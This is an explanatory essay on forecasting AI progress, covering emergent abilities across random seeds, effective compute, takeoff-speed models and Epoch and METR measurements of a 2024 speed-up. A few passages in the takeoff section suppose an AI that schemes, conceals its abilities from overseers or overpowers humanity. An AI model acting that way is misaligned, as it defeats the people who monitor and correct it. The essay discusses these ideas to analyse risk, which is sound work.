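Charts of ability against size usually show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Each model at a given size had a different *seed*, the number that determines its random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not.

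If 10% of runs succeed at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at the third, the average score rises evenly. But someone who trains a single model at each size will probably see a failure at the first size and a success at the third, and will report a jump between them. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two and three layers. In a similar experiment on counting, they could pick one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

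The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the worst loss on any token in the answer. The split also appeared in Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models. They reset part of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model in 80 random ways and trained each version further on news articles and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most versions could not answer in the right format. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. The evidence comes from small models and partly reset ones, because training large models from scratch with this many seeds is too expensive.

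Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect within training runs. They used Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to repeat a sequence from earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

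The scoring method is unlikely to explain this leap, because the probability of a single token is continuous and errors can't compound over one token. The leap coincided with a change in *attention*, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token influences the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns from up to 16 of the model's attention units into the version saved just before the leap, which gave that version most of the ability. Berti and colleagues find this kind of evidence about a model's internal workings more convincing than the shape of any score curve.

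A smooth score can also hide a change. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare letter by letter. Its loss curve showed no break, but word length, the number of correctly spelled words and the variety of vocabulary all shifted at about the same point early in training, when the model began to produce real words instead of fragments. One tiny model can show that such a change is possible, but not how common it is.

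According to Berti and colleagues, a 2025 study by Sun and Wang found that scores on twelve benchmarks changed gradually as models got larger, sometimes in waves, with no sharp transitions. The study covered 1,186 models from a public leaderboard on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Gains levelled off or became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Individual models may still have learned abruptly. If models with different training data each acquire a skill suddenly, but at different sizes, their average score will rise gradually.

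### A horizontal axis without dates

None of these charts shows how fast these abilities appeared in calendar time. GPT-3 learned three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters and five-digit arithmetic at 175 billion. The larger model took about 13 times as much compute to train, but OpenAI presented both in the same 2020 paper.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses such gaps in compute to argue that large surprises are unlikely. Its examples of dramatic gains came with at least ten times as much compute, and new models rarely exceed existing ones by that much. It adds that scores averaged over many tasks are fairly predictable, although forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute can be off by as much as 20 percentage points. The Pythia results are less reassuring. Their horizontal axis is the number of steps in one training run, and the later saved copies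 are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a leap between two of them takes less than 1% of the run.

### Which score is the right one

A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.80 gets all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts, so an ordinary exact-match test can't show whether it is improving, but a count of wrong tokens can. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore think continuous scores are probably better for forecasting, and say that anyone who prefers all-or-nothing scores may need far more test data.

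However, people often care about complete success. A password with one wrong character opens nothing, and a cyberattack that needs ten steps may do no damage if the ninth fails. In such cases the all-or-nothing score reflects the harm more closely, and its sharp rise is a real change in what someone can do with the model, even if a different score had been improving all along. Overseers do get more warning if somebody was tracking that other score. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want from it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise reads their argument as a point about predictability, not a case against all-or-nothing metrics.

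All-or-nothing benchmarks can also understate the danger, because they usually count one attempt per question. At p = 0.90, an exact match on 50 tokens succeeds 0.5% of the time, and a 100-question test will probably record no successes. But an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 99% chance of at least one. If a single failure would expose the attacker, the model needs to be much more reliable before it is useful. The right score therefore depends on how many attempts people can make and how much a failure would harm them.

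Forecasters can sometimes combine the two approaches by extending the smooth score and converting the result into a success rate. For exact match, they need to know how long the answers are and how far the errors depend on one another. Nobody yet has a general formula for converting the score when an ability depends on the model acquiring some internal mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that researchers will have to understand how and when such transitions occur before they can reliably predict dangerous abilities. The results on random seeds add a further difficulty, because a developer who knew that half of all training runs at a given size would acquire an ability still could not tell in advance whether its one large model would acquire it.

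## Takeoff models in which smooth progress is fast

A chart of ability against training compute has no dates on it, so it can't show whether two years or two months separate a useful AI system from a dangerous one. Models of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the world to far exceeding human ability, describe progress over calendar time. In several of them, takeoff is very fast even though ability never jumps.

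### Effective compute and the calendar

A company can improve a model by using more operations to train it or by getting more out of each operation. *Effective compute* combines the two. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, already converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in compute. Tom Davidson, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines effective compute for the largest training run as

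effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

If one operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, a run of 10^25 operations in 2025 counts as 10^26 in 2020 terms. Because the three factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. If software becomes ten times as efficient in a year and spending also rises tenfold, effective compute grows by two orders of magnitude.

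Let C be a model's capability on some metric, and E the base-10 logarithm of its effective compute. By the chain rule,

dC/dt = dC/dE × dE/dt.

Capability gained per year equals the capability gained per order of magnitude of effective compute (dC/dE) times the orders of magnitude added per year (dE/dt). A chart of capability against effective compute shows only dC/dE, the slope of the line. That slope can stay constant while yearly progress accelerates, because developers can add effective compute faster each year.

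*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a scale on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among Meta's Llama models, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 points on average. The paper also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score about sixfold a year, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models, which adds another 0.6 orders of magnitude.

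Together these add up to 1.4 orders of magnitude and about 0.54 points a year, almost the same as the 0.55 points that Ho and colleagues observed among leading models. They calculated the algorithmic figure from the same scores, so the match is not an independent check.

Suppose a dangerous ability lies three orders of magnitude beyond today's best model. That gap is about 1.2 points, slightly more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took OpenAI 29 months. The table compares the measured pace with a scenario in which algorithms improve ten times as fast.

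| | Measured pace | Algorithms ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude a year from compute | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Orders of magnitude a year from algorithms | 0.8 | 8 |
| Points per order of magnitude | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Points per year | 0.54 | 3.3 |
| Time to cross three orders of magnitude | 26 months | 4 months |

The two cases form the same straight line when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. A company that releases a model every three months would put eight points on that line in the first case and one in the second.

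The two cases do look different when plotted against raw training compute, because better algorithms raise the score without adding compute. Training runs grow about 19-fold during the slower crossing but only 1.6-fold during the faster one, so the faster line is nearly vertical. An analyst using raw compute would report a sharp break that would not appear on a plot against effective compute.

### How fast algorithms improve

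The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which Llama family they used to separate compute from algorithms. With compute growing as before, three orders of magnitude would take almost five years at the low end and 16 months at the high end. Their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold when they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

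MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute later models need to match a level others have already reached falls 16- to 60-fold per year. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Such models are easy to catch up with, so the figure reflects imitators' progress more than the pace at the frontier.

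Gundlach and colleagues question whether efficiency improves at a single measurable rate. Earlier work had estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. When Gundlach's team retrained small language models with various innovations removed, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. They also found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated that the switch to early Transformers made training about 352 times more efficient.

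Much of what looked like a steady supply of new algorithms may therefore have been one invention from 2017 that became more valuable as companies trained larger models. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, but the advantage was already growing within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the advantage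 over ordinary Transformers also grows with scale, so zero is probably too low, though the rate still depends on the baseline.

Forethought, a research group, also reports what the same projections imply with compute held fixed. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. The doubling time is about 7 months with growing compute and about 13 months with fixed compute. This counts against any forecast in which algorithms improve rapidly while the supply of chips barely changes, including the right-hand column of the table above.

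### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson calculated the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance runs from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to switch to AI and could do so within a year. Davidson's best guess for the distance was four orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a plausible range of one to eight.

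The evidence for this distance is thin. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which suggests one order of magnitude could be enough. But language models seemed likely to need four orders of magnitude more compute to solve some benchmarks than others, and the tasks in a whole economy vary more than benchmarks do.

Davidson first estimated the speed of takeoff assuming no help from AI. Effective compute then grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 later, once companies can no longer raise the share of the world's chips that goes into their largest training run. At an average of 0.5, takeoff lasts eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthened it to twelve. Letting AI automate part of the research and part of the economy shortened it to five, because each gain in capability then brings the next one sooner. Davidson also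 ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

The measured pace of 1.4 orders of magnitude a year is almost three times Davidson's average of 0.5. If it continued, four orders of magnitude would take less than three years, even without any feedback from AI. But part of that pace comes from rising spending, which can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long.

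Assuming no discontinuity, Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five years. Davidson's overall estimate for less than a year was about 25%. It rose to about 40% if training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms, instead of Davidson's median of 10^36. A lower requirement leaves a smaller gap to close, and companies could still put a much larger share of the world's chips into one training run.

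The length of takeoff also depends on which tasks are used to define its start. Davidson's median was three years using tasks in the general economy and five using tasks in AI research and development. Research is probably easier to automate, so AI would already be doing much of it by the time it could do 20% of other tasks.

Davidson acknowledges that the model cannot forecast when an AI will understand its own situation or become better than humans at deception, though he thinks both plausibly correlate with milestones it can forecast. A forecast of the share of tasks AI can do is therefore only a rough guide to when AI could scheme.

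### Can automated research speed itself up?

Davidson's later work examines whether AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed supply of chips, a scenario called a *software intelligence explosion*. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the usual test, which divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The result, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when inputs double once.

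In the simplest version, the input is the total research done so far, and AI researchers work at a rate proportional to their efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so if the first took six months, infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and progress slows.

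Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind such explosions lack adequate support. Diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt a runaway, but they don't rule out crossing the gap quickly. Suppose r is 0.7, efficiency has been doubling every 4.6 months (the sixfold yearly rate), and automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast. The next eight doublings take about 13 months instead of 37, and the ninth is the first to take longer than 4.6 months. With compute still growing by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the two together would cross the gap of three orders of magnitude in just over a year.

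Training time is another obstacle. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become vertical if each round of improvement takes a fixed amount of time, however large the improvements are. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training a model from scratch takes months and that finding better algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They think that AI researchers could work around both, and that past returns to research may have been high enough for an intelligence explosion.

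The need for experiments is probably the harder problem. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests on a model with 165 million parameters, in which three innovations that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold. The Transformer reduces it 10- to 50-fold, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that such scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of past gains. Automated researchers without many chips might never notice the next one. Even human researchers with growing budgets took until 2022 to correct a mistake in how they divided compute between model size and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this was partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large.

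According to Josephson, Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs are now at the frontier. Josephson answers that leading companies' "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than a few years ago. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further, with a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. Their model excludes a software-only explosion by assumption, so it can't be evidence against one.

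In a 2026 article, Davidson concedes that scale-dependent algorithms count against an explosion but considers the effect small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the successor, the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To imitate a fixed supply of chips, it should instead run the 2026 algorithms with 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, a 2.5-fold gain. The two estimates are close because the comparison covers only one year of compute growth, whereas a comparison with LSTMs covers many.

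Comparing with last year's algorithms is better than comparing with LSTMs, but the numbers in this example are invented, so we can't conclude from them that the remaining error is small. Even here, the growth in efficiency falls by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which is enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9 and turn an explosion into a slowdown. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real figures. Forethought adds that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. With training runs of 10^32 operations, researchers might find improvements that nobody can find at 10^27, and these might sustain a loop that would fizzle out today.

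Automation outside software research could also strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in other sectors and the extra output that pays for more of it. In their simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to unbounded growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough, and much of the sceptics' doubt is about whether they will be. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. Until someone runs them, the nearest evidence is whether progress at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI has sped up as AI does more of their research.

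### Slow, fast and smooth

Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, output takes 23 years to double. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the dispute is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. If weaker systems have already transformed the world by then, takeoff is slow. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

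"Slow" is a confusing name for a smooth takeoff. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon describes having long assumed that it meant a takeoff lasting more years, whereas Christiano's side used it to mean a smooth one. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner on average, because people would be using AI to improve AI throughout instead of only near the end. Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp" for the shape of the curve, leaving "fast" and "slow" to describe calendar time. In these terms, Davidson's takeoff is smooth and quite possibly fast.

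Christiano's test also depends on its metric. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can develop gradually and have little effect on total output until it is almost transformative. Suppose AI produces 0.2% of world output and grows tenfold a year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 105 after one year, 126 after two and 309 after three. Output more than doubles in the third year without first doubling over a four-year period, so Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff. On a logarithmic scale, however, the AI sector's output follows a straight line throughout.

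In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected a more extreme version of this, in which regulation and slow adoption would keep world output on trend until an AI powerful enough to bypass them killed everyone. Yudkowsky granted that a slightly weaker system always comes first, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. If each neutron in a nuclear pile produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations less than 0.01% of the original number remain. If the average is 1.001, the number grows without limit, and after 10,000 generations it is about 22,000 times the original. Yudkowsky also argued that chimpanzees share at least 95% of the human brain's design but have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

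Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful and so will find and sell the intermediate versions. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a huge investment, someone would have profited six months earlier from a weaker one at half the price. Grace's finding that product features jumped far more often than other metrics gives this weak support. Yudkowsky replied that this explains away the most relevant precedent. Evolution reached general intelligence through a fairly small change to a primate brain, so AI developers might also find a small change with enormous effects.

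Extending the chain rule by one step shows where the two differ:

impact per year = impact per unit of capability × capability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year.

Davidson's fast takeoffs need only the last factor to become large. Yudkowsky thinks the other two can also rise suddenly, so even a small increase in effective compute could transform AI's capabilities or their effect on the world. Christiano expects competing developers to exploit every intermediate step, which would keep both of those factors moderate. Using effective compute as the horizontal axis therefore settles an argument about calendar time, but not this disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

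Yudkowsky's warning that an AI might conceal its ability concerns the first factor. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious, but one that could hide everything would have no such reason to hold back.

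## The 2024 speed-up on four capability measures

Takeoff models predict that AI progress will accelerate once AI does much of the research. On several metrics, it already accelerated in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI's estimates of this speed-up range from 40% to more than 100%. A more basic doubt is whether any of these metrics has a unit in which an acceleration could be measured.

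### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. At first nearly every model scores close to zero, and before long nearly every new model scores close to 100%, so a single test can rarely compare models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests together, using a method that Ho and colleagues adapted from item response theory. Examiners use this theory to compare people who have answered different questions. In the AI version, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

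score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function σ turns the gap between them into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how fast the score climbs around that point. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but Epoch AI points out that it also saturates quickly.

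Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 2.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 98% | 50% |

Now suppose researchers have tested A only on the easy benchmark and C only on the hard one. Both scored 50%, so we can't tell from these scores alone which model is more capable. But researchers have tested B on both. B scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which places it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the hard one, which places it one unit below. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder than the easy one, and C is two units more capable than A.

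Ho and colleagues did the same with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores that covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The data fix neither the zero nor the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. It re-estimates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly without anyone retesting it. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

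### Task length and its logarithm

To estimate time horizons, METR measures task difficulty directly. It pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

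In the simplest version, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 67% for a one-hour task and 33% for a four-hour task. This is the ECI formula with a slope of 1, log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty.

The curve averages over tasks that differ a great deal. GPT-5's horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

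Analysts plot the logarithm of the horizon partly because the values run from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The logarithm also makes the trend less dependent on which testers METR hires. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis's essay on AI metrics, notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. If every tester were ten times as fast, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but on a logarithmic chart the line would move down without changing slope.

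### Eight curves and four metrics

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace on four metrics. The first was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index, which Epoch built by applying item response theory to individual questions from several benchmarks. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric, with time measured in years.

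| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Line with an optional bend | Two joined lines, if the data favour a bend | One change of slope, but no jump |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
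| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Acceleration that itself speeds up |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth to infinity at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can usually fit past data better than a straight line, even if it can't predict new data. Epoch therefore tested the curves by *cross-validation*, scoring them on data left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the earliest models and predicted the later ones, then repeated this with one more model added each time. For the ECI, the first fit stopped at June 2024. Epoch had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out single models or short stretches of data changed which curve ranked first, and repeated the analysis on four versions of each dataset.

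Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best. It has a one-off jump, then a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But on any single metric, some of the continuously accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts because the split implies a new constant pace, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that progress will keep getting faster.

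The reasoning split was also the only one of the eight curves that could contain a jump. Epoch chose its candidates in 2026, when people already knew that reasoning models had raised scores, so the split's success in this test is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Models began to write out their reasoning, and companies began to use more reinforcement learning in training and more compute for each answer.

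A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three metrics that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

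### How the size of the break moved

Epoch's researchers have published several estimates of the speed-up. Ho and colleagues report slopes in the index's original units, and one of those units equals about 24 ECI points. The last row of the table uses the trend lines that Epoch published with its September 2026 data.

| Analysis | Slope before, per year | Slope after, per year | Slope ratio | Date of change |
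|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models since 2023 | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues, older models included | – | – | about 1.7 | mid-2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, time horizon, same study | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI, models split by type | 6.4 points | 14.2 points | 2.2 | September 2024 |

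The third estimate comes from Epoch AI's study of 17 record-setting models. Its 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the breakpoint interval had ended.

The method may explain some of this mismatch. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the breakpoint, so the fit could not include a jump. If scores did jump in September, the best pair of joined lines would probably bend earlier and then rise too steeply. When Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning line started 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace of 6.4 points a year. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5, the lead over the old line had grown to almost three years,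 as one would expect if progress had accelerated.

The old pace depends heavily on GPT-4, the first model in the split analysis. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a score of 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus set the next record almost a year later with 126.5. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The slope of 6.4 therefore averages a year of almost no progress with a year of fast progress, and the pace had picked up before reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models did in that second year. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by several points, and Epoch scores the June 2023 version about four points lower. If the first version's true score was lower too, there was more progress in the first year than these scores show.

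The earlier study began with models from December 2021, so its first line includes the steep climb to GPT-4. That is probably one reason it found 8.3 points a year instead of 6.4. In Epoch AI's summary of the study, the researchers warn that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Searching for a breakpoint can also produce false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran their search on synthetic data with no acceleration, it found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, their ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detection. Epoch's later study gives somewhat better evidence of acceleration. The researchers resampled their data 2,000 times, and the bent line beat the straight one in 90% of the samples on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one. They did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth.

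Time-horizon estimates have changed even when the models stayed the same. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling times changed as follows.

| Models included | Doubling time with old tasks | Doubling time with new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
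| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had no new results for models from before 2023, so both figures in the first row use the old results. The trend became steeper in the later rows because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks show a slightly different trend because their mix of difficulty is slightly different. Only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and it relies on estimates for the rest.

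METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that noise in the human times may be inflating the best models' horizons. Correcting for it would cut them by about 30%, though the right figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, though METR says the model's high scores on those tasks seem legitimate.

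*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning. The ECI showed no sign of a further speed-up by mid-August 2026. The best score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, two points below the reasoning line but within its 90% band.

More recently, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had made a median prediction that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. The estimate for Astra is rough because the model scores near the ceiling of their test, but even the low end of their wider range is eight minutes.

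### Equal steps and equal gains

All these slopes depend on the assumption that a point on the index means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that nothing in the data supports this, because the equal steps come from the logistic formula.

In the example with models A, B and C, each step is defined as one unit of capability. On the easy benchmark, the first step raises the score by 38 percentage points and the second by 10. If a straight line between 0% and 100% replaced the logistic curve, the first step would look almost four times as large as the second on that benchmark. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line on the real data, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868 against 0.864.

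Lewis thinks this choice changes only the fine detail. The more serious problem is that the method assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores show which model is better but not by how much.

If only the order of models on a scale is meaningful, any acceleration can be removed by rescaling. For example, if Epoch counted each point above 127 as 0.54 of a point below it, the models would keep their order but the April 2024 bend would disappear. A model's score could even be defined as the date when the best model first reached its level, in which case progress would always be exactly one year per year.

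### One error in two indices

Epoch's researchers cite the time horizon as support for the acceleration in the ECI. Lewis suspects that both measures contain the same error. From 2024 onwards, designers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models are strongest. Adding these benchmarks may have shifted the ECI's measure of general ability towards those skills. By Lewis's calculation, the newer benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep in slope, on average, as those from before 2024.

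METR's tasks change in a similar way as they get longer. The shortest quarter are mostly single steps of software work, and most of the rest require many steps. The time-horizon trend bends at about the point where models had mastered the single-step tasks. Because errors compound over many steps, steady improvement on single steps could look like an acceleration once models reach the longer tasks.

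Lewis also found that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes would lower its horizon by about 25%. The fitted curve would become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length, so a more reliable model would score worse. This suggests that one logistic curve doesn't describe both short and long tasks well.

WeirdML's straight line fits this explanation, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope. But Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The ECI formula already includes a slope for each benchmark, so newer benchmarks could be steeper without distorting the index. Refitting the ECI on only the older or only the newer benchmarks would be a more direct test. Lewis did not try this, because the remaining data would probably be too sparse to show a change even if one had occurred.

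### What agreement and forecasts can support

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index predicts a different measure, the time horizon. They fitted a formula that converts capability into the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. The index is also fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when they used all of them.

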